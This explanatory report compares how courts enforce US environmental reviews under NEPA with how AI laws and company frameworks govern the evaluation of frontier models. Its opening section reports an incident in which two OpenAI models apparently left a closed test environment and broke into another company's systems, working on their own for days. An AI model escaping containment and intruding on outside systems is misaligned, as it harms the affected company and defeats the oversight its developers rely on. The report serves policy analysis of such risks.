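Some requirements in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework apply before release. For models rated Critical, the framework's highest level of risk, the company promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A model is rated Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

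In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had left a closed test environment and broken into another company's systems. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several safety experts thought the incident might have met the Critical definition. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI would have the required safeguards in place before going further. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed, based on a plain reading of the criteria.

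Johnson also explained how OpenAI could disagree. The definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in this incident may not have included the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. One successful break-in also does not prove that a model could defeat many well-defended systems, though this objection does not apply to the second part of the definition.

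OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a thorough review with outside advisers, under the company's Safety and Security Committee, followed by a public technical report. That is a reasonable response within days of an incident. But the promise to halt development can work only if the company decides quickly whether it applies. If the review takes months and development continues, the company won't know whether it should have halted that work until the work has already been done.

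The critics also asked about OpenAI's safeguards against misbehaviour during internal use. In the earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had said it needed these only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The models in the July incident reportedly operated by themselves for days, so OpenAI would find it much harder to give that answer again.

OpenAI later tightened its process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The first review comes when loss of control should be assessed, at the start of internal use. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe.

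It might not have prevented the July incident, because those models were still being tested. OpenAI dealt with that stage separately, by cutting frontier training off from the live internet and having its strongest models look for ways out of the containment. The company still runs the reviews itself, so people who want the model will be judging the evidence against it, which is the same weakness that NOAA's second look at the whale hunt had.

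### What the EU Code and SB 53 require at each stage

Both sets of rules ask for the most at release.

| Stage | EU Code | SB 53, for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Quick tests at points the developer chooses | A published framework, but no test at a set point |
| Internal use | Quick tests, with a full assessment if the results call for one | A framework that covers the risks of internal use, and regular summaries to the state |
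| Public release | A completed full assessment and a report to the AI Office | A published transparency report with a summary of the risk assessments |

The Code by Samwald and colleagues lets a signatory define its trigger points by time, computing power, stage of development, who has access or which tools the model can use. A careful developer could therefore put one just before staff first use the model. The tests at these points don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, and may be entirely automated. The developer must investigate further if the results are worrying, but a shallow test is less likely to produce a worrying result.

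The Code separately requires the developer to confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission that a model meets the AI Act's threshold, and at least two weeks before release. This prevents a company from writing its rules on launch day, though it may still write them after training has begun and some early results are available.

SB 53 deals with internal use more explicitly. A large developer's framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. The statute does not define "extensively", so a developer can let a small team use a model for weeks before it considers the review due. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk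 from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. A model put into use the day after one summary could be in use for nearly three months before the state receives the next.

Neither the Code nor SB 53 generally requires a full assessment before staff start using a model. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow such a requirement if it writes one into its published framework. A company that announces one only in a blog post can drop it more easily.

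## Which safeguards courts have enforced

NEPA carries no fines. If an agency skimps on a review, usually nothing happens unless somebody sues and a federal judge agrees with them, so the Act's strength depends on what judges will enforce. In May 2025 the Supreme Court sharply reduced what they will enforce. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a law that limits who can sue and what they can win.

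### How a judge decides a NEPA case

Suppose the Forest Service approves the nine-mile road after a short environmental assessment, and the local angling club sues. The club has standing, the right to bring the case, because its members fish the two streams. It must also show that a court order could help, but judges relax this requirement when an agency has skipped a procedure, so the club doesn't have to prove that a better study would have led the agency to refuse the permit. The approval must be final, so a judge will normally dismiss a lawsuit over a draft or a plan the agency is still discussing.

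The judge then decides the case on the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had when it made its decision. There are no witnesses and usually no new evidence. If the club sent the agency a trout count during the review, the judge can ask why the agency ignored it, but will usually refuse to look at a count done after the permit was issued. In *California v. Norton*, the same rule stopped the Interior Department from explaining after the fact why it had used an exclusion.

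The judge decides whether the agency took a hard look by applying the Administrative Procedure Act's ban on "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. The agency loses if it overlooked an important part of the problem or if its explanation contradicts its own evidence. It can win even if the judge thinks its study is mediocre.

When an agency lost, judges traditionally chose between vacatur, which cancels the approval, and sending the matter back for more analysis while the approval stayed in force. They weighed how serious the mistake was against how much disruption cancellation would cause, a test named after *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). To win an injunction against work on the site, challengers had to prove more, including harm that money could not repair. A company that has already graded six miles of road has a better argument about disruption than one that hasn't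 started, so a slow lawsuit helps the company.

### The Utah railway

The Uinta Basin in north-eastern Utah produces waxy crude oil. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the basin to the national network, so that trains could carry the oil to refineries in other states. The project needed approval from the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses new railways. The Board wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. It acknowledged that the line might lead to more drilling in the basin (upstream effects) and more refining elsewhere (downstream effects), but it did not study either in detail.

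The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval in 2023 because it thought the Board could reasonably foresee these effects and should have analysed them. On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The vote was 8–0 (ELR, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025), and Justice Gorsuch took no part.

An agency writing an impact statement has to decide how far to trace each effect, how many alternatives to compare and how much detail to give. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices, held that judges owe "substantial deference" to those choices if they are reasonable and the agency explains them. In their review of the first year of rulings under the decision, O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues at the law firm Latham & Watkins highlight his instruction that courts must not "micromanage"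 such choices.

He also held that an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, or that it has no power to regulate. NEPA requires agencies to study the "proposed action", which here was a railway, not an oil field. The limit based on an agency's power came from *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004). According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the Court reaffirmed that an agency can leave out effects it has no authority to prevent.

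An agency must still study effects beyond the construction site, such as silt from the mining road that kills fish thirty miles downstream. But the Forest Service could now probably leave the mine's pollution out of the study, even though the road serves only the mine, because the mine is on private land and the agency doesn't license it. The timber sales in *Thomas v. Peterson* are a harder case because the Forest Service controlled both the road and the logging.

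Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson concurred in the result on narrower grounds. They reasoned that the Board had no legal authority to reject the railway over what other companies would do with the oil, so studying those effects could not have influenced its decision. An agency that does have the power to refuse a project because of its downstream effects may still be able to ignore them under the majority's reasoning, but not under the concurrence's.

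Lawyers disagree about how much of this was new. The law firm Hogan Lovells wrote that the decision "fundamentally altered" judicial review of impact statements. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) left open whether the Court had clarified the old standards, modified them or announced new ones. Lower courts have treated the decision as a real change. The Ninth Circuit, long the most favorable court for challengers, wrote that agencies need not "compose the Aeneid". The D.C. Circuit adopted Kavanaugh's phrase "course correction" and accepted that its 2017 ruling on emissions from power plants supplied by a pipeline no longer stood.

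Courts defer to an agency's judgement about facts and detail, but in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what a law means. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026) reconciled the two by saying that courts defer on science and technical matters but decide legal questions for themselves. An agency therefore gets much more leeway on how carefully it studied a road than on whether NEPA applied to the road.

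### How often agencies win

According to Danko and colleagues, agencies have won all 18 NEPA cases the Supreme Court has heard. Federal appeals courts have been less one-sided. Danko and colleagues counted 31 decisions in 2025 with a NEPA ruling they could score, which divide as follows.

| Appeals decisions in 2025 | Agency won | Mixed | Agency lost | Outright win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before *Seven County* | 11 | 5 | 3 | 58% |
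| After *Seven County* | 11 | 1 | 0 | 92% |
| Whole year | 22 | 6 | 3 | 71% |

The jump fits what the Supreme Court told judges to do, but it is based on only 12 decisions made after the ruling. If two of those had gone the other way, the rate would have been 75 percent. Four of the 12 also involved the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which won all eight of its cases that year, including those decided before the ruling.

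Agencies won outright in 83 percent of the decisions about impact statements and 60 percent of those about environmental assessments, which are shorter. This gave cautious agencies a reason to write the longer document, since it would be easier to defend. That reason may be weakening, because O'Connor and colleagues report that the Eighth Circuit now thinks deference to agencies has "even greater force" for assessments, since the law requires less of them.

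Losing in court has also rarely stopped a project. Danko and colleagues found that in three 2025 appeals about the remedy, the courts cancelled nothing. The Ninth Circuit decided that cancelling a set of leases would do more harm than the procedural errors justified. The D.C. Circuit left approvals for gas export projects in Texas in force because the agency had already studied the projects at length and cancelling the approvals would have badly disrupted them. The third appeal concerned the sightseeing flights in *Marin Audubon*. A concurring judge pointed out that cancelling the flight plan immediately would have left the winning challengers worse off than if they had never sued, so leaving an approval in place isn't always a defeat for challengers.

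Judges did still cancel some approvals after *Seven County*. Bloomberg Government counted three by March 2026, at all levels of the federal courts.

None of these figures measures how good agencies' reviews are, because litigated cases are not a random sample. Suppose agencies write 1,000 assessments, of which 100 are inadequate. Opponents have the money to challenge 30, and they choose well, so 20 of the 30 are inadequate. Government lawyers see that they will lose 15 of those cases, so the agencies withdraw and redo the assessments. The courts decide the remaining 15 cases correctly, and agencies win ten, or 67 percent. Nobody could infer from that win rate that 90 percent of the original assessments were adequate, or that 80 inadequate ones were never challenged.

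Appeals courts have averaged about 24 NEPA decisions a year since 2006. The Ninth Circuit, whose states contain most of the country's federal land, issued 49 percent of them.

### Rules from Congress, the White House and the judges

Some of NEPA's safeguards are in the statute. Others were in the regulations that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978, and judges developed the rest. Until recently an agency had to follow them all, so a safeguard's source hardly mattered except in litigation.

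This changed with *Marin Audubon* in November 2024. Neither side had questioned the council's regulations, but two of the three judges said the council had never had the power to issue binding ones. Congress had created it to advise the president, and its rules rested on an order President Carter signed in 1977. The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case, and most of its judges noted that the panel had not needed to decide this point. By then the point hardly mattered, because President Trump had revoked Carter's order on 20 January 2025. The council repealed the regulations by an interim rule that took effect in April and confirmed the repeal in a final rule in January 2026.

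| Safeguard | Where it came from | After the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statement for foreseeable significant effects | Statute | Remains |
| Reasonable range of alternatives | Statute | Remains |
| Agency's own evaluation of an applicant's draft | Statute, since 2023 | Remains |
| Explanation based on the record | Administrative Procedure Act and court rulings | Remains |
| Study of connected actions together | Regulation and court rulings | Depends on the agency's own procedures and on the judge |
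| Study of cumulative effects | Regulation and court rulings | Depends on the agency's own procedures and on the judge |
| Draft impact statement for public comment | Regulation | Each agency decides |
| Consultants' disclosure of conflicts | Regulation | No common rule |
| No commitment before the review ends | Regulation and court rulings | Court rulings only |

Most of the rules aimed directly at circumvention were in the regulations. The statute required agencies to study their projects, and the regulations barred them from splitting a project up, committing to it early or hiring a consultant with a stake in the result. The repeal therefore left the basic duty in place but removed much of what had made it hard to avoid. An agency can keep the old rules in its own procedures.

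Now that the regulations are gone, a challenger who relies on *Delaware Riverkeeper* has to argue that the statute alone requires an agency to study connected projects together. The judge must then defer to the agency's judgment about where the project ends.

### The safeguards in order of strength

The order below is based on recent rulings, with more weight on those after *Seven County*. Each safeguard has only a few rulings, so neighbouring rows could easily swap places.

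| Safeguard | Leading recent ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the decision on the record | *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bureau of Land Management* (Ninth Circuit, 2025) | Agency lost on this point after *Seven County* |
| State where the work will happen | Two trial-court rulings on logging in grizzly habitat | Approvals cancelled after *Seven County* |
| Address a plainly relevant fact | *WildEarth Guardians v. U.S. Forest Service* (Tenth Circuit, 2025) | Agency lost before *Seven County* |
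| Answer contrary science | *WildEarth Guardians v. Wildlife Services* (Ninth Circuit, 2025) | Agency lost before *Seven County* |
| Combine connected actions | *Sierra Club v. FERC* (D.C. Circuit, 2025) | Agency won |
| Analyse distant effects | *Seven County* (Supreme Court, 2025) | Agency won |
| Cancel the approval | *City of Port Isabel v. FERC* (D.C. Circuit, 2025) | Approval stayed in force |

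The duty to explain has lasted best. *Center for Biological Diversity* concerned the Willow oil project in Alaska. The Bureau of Land Management had compared only alternatives that would fully develop the oil field, then approved a version that would not. The Ninth Circuit accepted the bureau's full-development standard and its analysis of greenhouse gases, but held that the bureau had not properly explained why it departed from the standard. This was the only appeals decision of 2025 in which an agency lost a NEPA claim after *Seven County*, and the only one of that year's nine challenges to agencies' alternatives to succeed. However, an agency can often satisfy the duty to explain by adding a few pages without changing its decision.

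In the grizzly cases, the Forest Service had found that two logging projects would not significantly affect the bears, but it had not decided where to build dozens of miles of road. Bears avoid roads, so the effect depends on where the roads go. Tyler Welti, a lawyer who represents companies seeking permits, told Bloomberg Government that these opinions were less about the adequacy of the reviews than about approving projects without saying where they would happen. In *Southeast Alaska Conservation Council v. U.S. Forest Service* (2020), a trial judge had already rejected a plan for logging on Prince of Wales Island that let the agency pick the sites later. Deference gives an agency little help here, since a judge doesn't need to know any biology to see that the agency hasn't specified the locations.

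Courts also still object when an agency mentions a relevant fact and then ignores it. In the Tenth Circuit case, the Forest Service acknowledged other herds nearby in its assessment of a grazing plan but did not consider the combined effects on them. Seth Jaffe, a lawyer at Foley Hoag, told Bloomberg Government that he expected challenges to survive *Seven County* where something is "demonstrably relevant" and "completely omitted". In September 2026 an appeals board inside the Interior Department gave this view some support when it suspended the approval of the first data centre on federal land because officials had relied on a review of a solar power plant, as Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reported. The board is part of the department, so its decision shows what officials still think the law requires but does not bind any court.

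The duty to respond to contrary science is less secure because enforcing it brings judges closer to a technical dispute. Wildlife Services, a federal programme that kills predators to protect livestock, lost in the Ninth Circuit because it had not properly answered studies that cast doubt on its methods. The court said an agency must engage with opposing research even if the agency disagrees with it or the research was done elsewhere. But an agency does not have to prove the research wrong or collect new data to settle the dispute. In the same year, the Fourth Circuit let agencies assume that protected species were present at a site in South Carolina instead of surveying for them. Both rulings came before *Seven County*, and an agency that devotes two reasonable paragraphs to the opposing studies would now probably survive a challenge.

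The duty to combine connected actions has become much weaker, as the four failed segmentation claims of 2025 showed. In 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *Arizona Mining Reform Coalition v. U.S. Forest Service* that the agency could leave a separate housing development out of its assessment of a mine. Claims about distant effects are even less likely to succeed, because the Supreme Court rejected them directly in *Seven County*. When the Sierra Club argued later in 2025 that regulators should have studied the extra gas drilling a pipeline might cause, the D.C. Circuit said the claim ran "headlong" into that decision.

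The last safeguard is a court's power to cancel a project's approval. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a court need not cancel an approval over a flawed impact statement unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a better study. Marotta predicted in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* that more projects would go ahead even where a court finds an error. Congress has since restricted cancellation further.

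### Congress limits lawsuits

In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, which would write "substantial deference" into NEPA and give judges 180 days to rule. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* shows that the bill also dealt with effects that are speculative or separate in time or place, and with agencies' power to revoke permits. The bill was still pending in the Senate in March 2026.

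A different bill became law. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, the House followed on 1 December, and the president signed it two days later, as The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) records. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes three changes to lawsuits over environmental reviews:

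- Opponents have 150 days to sue, where they used to have six years.
- Only people who commented during the public comment period can sue.
- A court that finds a flaw can only send the review back to the agency for correction.

There is a good case for the shorter deadline. A builder can't easily borrow money for a project that somebody might challenge in year five, and an angling club that has followed a road project from the start can write a complaint in five months. The rule about commenters also encourages people to raise a problem while the agency can still fix it. But much will depend on how judges apply that rule when an agency doesn't invite comments, as Interior didn't before approving the Velvet-Wood mine.

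The limit on remedies matters most for circumvention. Suppose a thorough assessment of the mining road would take ten months longer than a thin one, and a cancelled approval would delay the road by 30 months. A company that cares only about speed should choose the thin assessment if its chance of losing in court is below one in three, and otherwise the thorough one. If the court can only send the review back while construction continues, losing barely delays the road, so the thin assessment is faster however likely the company is to lose.

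Companies and officials also care about their reputations and relations with neighbours, and a corrected review can still add conditions to a permit. But the correction may arrive when the road is half built and worth finishing, given only the costs that remain.

The Act also makes permits harder to revoke. Geman (2026) reported in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* that this was a priority for renewable-energy companies and for Democrats angry at the administration's obstruction of those companies' projects. Oil companies, manufacturers and the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, also supported the bill. Many environmental advocates and several tribal groups opposed it. More lawsuits may also start in the appeals courts, which would remove one round of litigation. However, lawyers cautioned in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push*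 that this might not speed cases up much.

### The Guam permit

The Supreme Court is considering when a challenger can sue. The Air Force disposes of old explosives at Tarague Beach in Guam by burning and detonating them in the open, above the aquifer that supplies most of the island's drinking water. In 2021 it applied to Guam's environmental regulator to renew its hazardous-waste permit without conducting a NEPA review, and a local group, Prutehi Guåhan, sued.

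The Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for the group, as Greenberg Traurig's *Supreme Court Poised to Opine on Threshold for Administrative Procedure Act Review* explains. The court held that the Air Force's application was a final decision that the group could challenge, and that the Air Force should have done a NEPA review before applying. The Air Force argues that an application only starts a process, since the regulator can demand changes or refuse. The group responds that the Air Force had already decided where and how to destroy the explosives.

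The justices heard the case on 7 October 2026. According to Howard University News Service's *From Tarague Beach to the Supreme Court*, Chief Justice Roberts asked whether the Air Force's position meant that its action was "never final and, therefore, never reviewable". The government's lawyer replied that the application itself would never become final. Justice Sotomayor worried that a late ruling could undo years of work. Justice Kavanaugh found it "completely counterintuitive" that the Air Force might complete the whole permit process before beginning a NEPA review. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit* reported that the Court seemed reluctant to dismiss the challenge as premature.

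The case was still undecided on 2 December, when Waters (2026), in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*, described what it might clarify. If the group won, it would be the first challenger to win a NEPA case in the Supreme Court. If the Air Force wins on finality, an agency that needs a permit from somebody else could make its real choices early and say that nothing is final until the permit arrives. The Court could also avoid that problem by deciding that NEPA does not apply to such permits, which would end this lawsuit without settling much about timing.

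### How European courts differ

European judges have been stricter in enforcing the duty to assess. In *Wells* (case C-201/02, 2004), about a quarry in England, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national authorities must remedy a missing assessment, for example by revoking or suspending the consent. The court's rulings on the Doel reactors and the Derrybrien wind farm applied the same principle to projects that were already running.

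The two systems also differ on who has to prove that a mistake mattered. In *Gemeinde Altrip* (case C-72/12, 2013), about a flood-protection scheme on the Rhine, the European court held that national judges may uphold a consent despite a flawed assessment if the flaw made no difference to the decision, but may not make the challenger prove that the flaw mattered. Under *Seven County*, an approval normally survives unless there is reason to think a better study might have changed the result.

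Germany once had a rule, much like the new American one about commenters, that limited challengers to the objections they had raised during the administrative procedure. In *Commission v Germany* (case C-137/14, 2015), the European Court of Justice held that Germany could not restrict challengers this way, although it could refuse arguments made in bad faith.

Courts applying the European rules have also reached the opposite answer to the question in *Seven County*. In *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court applied British regulations based on the EIA Directive to an oil well. It held by three votes to two that the assessment had to include emissions from burning the oil, because everyone agreed that the oil would be burned. Surrey's council, like the Surface Transportation Board in *Seven County*, could say that it did not regulate refineries, but the majority considered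 whether the well would cause the emissions, not who controlled them.

European safeguards have their own weaknesses. The Court of Justice mostly decides whether a country had to assess a project and leaves national judges to review the assessment's quality, and they often defer to the authorities on technical points. Enforcement can take more than a decade, as it did at Derrybrien. The EU has also begun to loosen its rules. Since 2023, it has let countries exempt many renewable-energy projects from individual assessment in areas they have studied and set aside for such projects.

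### Whether the courts had gone too far

Supporters of the American retreat think judges had turned a duty to study projects into a power to block them. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, accuses the lower courts of "hyper-enforcing" NEPA's procedures until they often killed projects. Justice Kavanaugh similarly complained that officials who fear a lawsuit write ever longer statements, so projects take more time and money even when nobody sues. The railway's statement is a fair example, since it ran to 3,600 pages and the D.C. Circuit still found it insufficient.

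According to a House Natural Resources Committee memo (2024), litigation over an impact statement lasts 4.2 years on average. The committee was arguing for reform, and its average covers only projects challenged in court. Still, four years is long enough for a lender to abandon a solar farm or a power line, even if no judge orders work to stop. Since agencies win most cases, much of that delay affects projects whose reviews were lawful.

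Critics think the review has lost its force. Farber (2026) wrote in *What's Left of NEPA?* that the Act had been "dramatically weakened" in three years and found it remarkable that reformers still wanted to weaken it more. Melissa Hornbein of the Western Environmental Law Center told Bloomberg Government that agencies were now acting as if NEPA were meaningless. The environmental law group Earthjustice argued in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (Sankar, 2026) that without real remedies the Act would be almost impossible to enforce, "especially against bad faith actors". These critics bring NEPA cases or sympathise with those who do, but the point about bad faith doesn't depend on who makes it. An agency that wants to do a proper study will do one under either set of rules, so the threat of cancellation mattered for agencies that don't want to.

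The evidence of delay supports a short deadline for lawsuits and some limit on how far a study must trace a project's effects, but it gives much less support for abolishing courts' power to cancel approvals. Appeals courts had already become reluctant to use that power, and in *Seven County* the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether a better study might have changed the decision. Under that approach, a court could leave a sound project's approval in place despite a missing paragraph in the study, and still cancel the approval of a logging road that nobody had mapped.

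## How far the record predicts what will happen to AI evaluations

No environmental case can show that an AI company is avoiding scrutiny. The cases can support a prediction about AI, though, if the conditions that led to avoidance in environmental review exist there too. The argument has five premises:

1. The party that wants to go ahead supplies most of the evidence.
2. Delay costs that party more than a thin assessment does.
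3. The rules leave it some choice over how closely anyone looks.
4. Outsiders can check that choice only if there is a record of it and somebody has the right to challenge it.
5. AI assessment shares these features.

If all five premises hold, AI assessment should develop similar kinds of avoidance. This doesn't require dishonesty, because a company that faces dozens of defensible choices about what to test and when will tend to prefer the ones that let it release the model sooner. But each premise faces a serious objection, and some of these objections change the prediction.

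### Control of the evidence

A developer that lied about what its public model can do would probably be caught. Anyone with a subscription can test the model, just as the mining company's opponents can walk to the two streams and count trout, and some of those testers would like to embarrass the developer.

*Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (Froomkin, 2015) points out that outsiders can measure pollution by sampling the air or water, but can see only some of the personal data that companies collect and none of what happens to it in storage. AI is partly like each. Outsiders can sample a released model's answers, but before release they have nothing to sample. Even afterwards, they usually can't test the version without safeguards or the newer one that staff are already using.

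The developer therefore has the most control over the evidence when it decides whether to release a model, and less afterward. False claims about a public model are thus less likely than the environmental record would suggest, and it makes more sense to look for avoidance in thin testing of internal models.

### What delay costs and what harm costs

An AI developer often has more to lose from a bad assessment than a road builder does. When silt from a new road kills trout, anglers bear most of the loss, but when a model deletes its customers' files, the customers leave and some of them sue. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. Brundage and colleagues say that buyers, investors and insurers want reliable checks on AI companies' safety claims. If a hospital or bank insists on such checks, a thorough assessment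 helps the developer win its business.

These pressures work best on harms that are common, easy to trace and small compared with the company. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, which is an expected damage of $500 million. A company worth $200 billion can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $20 million. If it cared only about its own money, it would refuse to spend $30 million on work that eliminated the risk, even though everyone else would gain more than sixteen times what the work cost.

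A company can also misjudge a danger to itself. BP put its costs from the Macondo blowout at more than $60 billion. The possibility of such a loss gave it a strong financial reason to assess the risk properly, yet nobody tested its claim that it could handle a huge spill.

So the objection holds for everyday failures but is weak for catastrophes, which are the main concern of frontier AI assessments. Developers probably test thoroughly for mistakes that annoy customers, and probably face less commercial pressure to test for failures that could kill people who aren't their customers.

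### Rules with a limit in them

Unlike NEPA, some AI rules set limits. Under the EU Code and several companies' frameworks, a bad result, honestly reported, can stop a model's release.

This is an advantage of the AI rules, but it also gives developers more reason to avoid a bad result. Factories in Gujarat had a legal pollution limit, and their auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below it.

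The US Endangered Species Act shows how hard it can be to tell whether a limit is working. It bars federal agencies from approving projects likely to jeopardise a protected species. Malcom and Li (2015) examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between January 2008 and April 2015, and found no case in which a finding of jeopardy had stopped or extensively altered a project. This result fits two explanations. Applicants may have redesigned their projects early because they knew about the limit, which would mean it worked very well, or officials may have avoided findings that would have stopped a project. If no AI developer ever reports an unacceptable risk, outsiders will have the same difficulty telling whether the limit worked.

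Legislators can also remove a limit before anyone tests it. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the version of the RAISE Act enacted in December 2025 prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm. The amended penalty section, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), does not list such deployments as a violation. New York can still penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, as California and Illinois can, so in these three states the developer writes the limit that the state enforces.

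Developers would have a lot of discretion even if lawmakers wrote tighter rules, because the science is unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews each stage of the risk management process and finds no stable scientific consensus. It also finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system. A judge in a road case can compare the agency's trout survey with an accepted method, but many AI risks have no accepted method of assessment, so a developer could do a poor assessment and still be hard to fault.

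### Who can enforce the AI laws

An angling club can sue the Forest Service over an inadequate environmental review, but under the new AI laws almost nobody outside government can sue over an inadequate evaluation.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). In New York, the maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Public.Law lists the grounds as failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. An earlier text of the New York law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), allowed penalties of up to $10 million for some violations. The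 New York Law Journal (2025), which called the stakes "modest", reported that the governor had pressed hard for lower penalties.

Illinois copied New York's penalty amounts. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that it added a penalty for failing to obtain the required independent audit. Illinois also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes an exception for statements made in good faith. A developer that honestly believed a careless assessment might therefore escape a penalty for repeating its conclusions.

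The EU's powers are much stronger. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate the model, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that builds products on someone else's model can file a formal complaint, and an official panel of scientists can send the Commission an alert. Anyone else can complain to a national authority, but the Act gives them no way to force the Commission to act.

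| Law | Who can seek a penalty | Maximum penalty | Whether an outsider can sue over a poor assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Not expressly barred, but no clear route |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | The Act creates no right to sue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | The Act creates no right to sue |
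| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Act creates no right to sue |
| NEPA | Nobody | None | Yes, within limits, under a different statute |

The size of the penalty matters because a developer can weigh it against the cost of delay. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $10 billion, and a more thorough evaluation would delay a model by three weeks at $20 million a week, or $60 million in total. A $3 million penalty would be too small to make the delay worth accepting, even if it were certain. A fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $300 million, which would make the delay worth accepting if the chance of being fined were above one in five. A state could allege several violations at once, but it would need at least twenty at $3 million each to match the cost of the delay.

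A public accusation can also cost a company far more than the penalty. But someone has to make the accusation, so it again matters who can bring a case.

### The small opening in California

The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that New York and Illinois expressly disclaim any private right to sue, while California lets only its attorney general seek the penalties but has no similar disclaimer. Private plaintiffs may therefore be able to sue under California's unfair-competition law. The state's courts have let people use that law against business practices that violate another statute, even when that statute gives them no right to sue.

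A private plaintiff who takes this route must have lost money or property because of the practice, and can generally get only an order to stop it and some money back. A customer who paid for a model because the developer falsely described its safety tests might qualify, but someone who only fears that the model will help a terrorist almost certainly would not. Applied to a NEPA dispute over a road, the same rule might allow a suit by someone who had paid to use the road, but not by an angler who fishes downstream.

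California also lets certain employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. According to Regulatory Oversight, they can win an injunction and their lawyers' fees. These employees know more than any outsider, and a lawsuit could reveal documents. But the case would be about how the company treated the employee, so a judge could rule for the employee without deciding whether the risk assessment was adequate.

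### What the public can read

A right to sue over a decision is of little use without an administrative record of it. AI companies aren't agencies, so their release decisions produce no such record unless a law requires one.

California requires some reporting but keeps much of it private. SB 53 exempts three things from the state's public records law: reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of the risks of internal use, and reports from covered employees. There are good reasons for this. An incident report might describe an attack that still works, and employees may stay silent if their employer can read what they wrote. But an outsider who suspects that a company used a model internally before assessing it can't get the summary through a public records request.

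From January 2027 California's emergency services office must publish a yearly report on incidents, though ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that the information will be anonymised and combined. Readers may therefore learn the total number of incidents but not how many each company had.

New York will let members of the public report safety incidents to the state, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. Government Technology reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and issue annual reports. Those reports could be useful if they name companies and give reasons for any criticism.

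Illinois comes closest to creating a record that somebody could use later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer must publish a redacted copy of each audit report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. The developer must also keep the report for as long as the model exists and for five years afterwards. If a model causes a disaster in 2031, investigators should be able to read what an auditor wrote about its developer in 2028.

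### Enforcement so far

Enforcement has barely begun. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, the European Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models for four months, and California's suit against OpenAI relies on laws older than SB 53.

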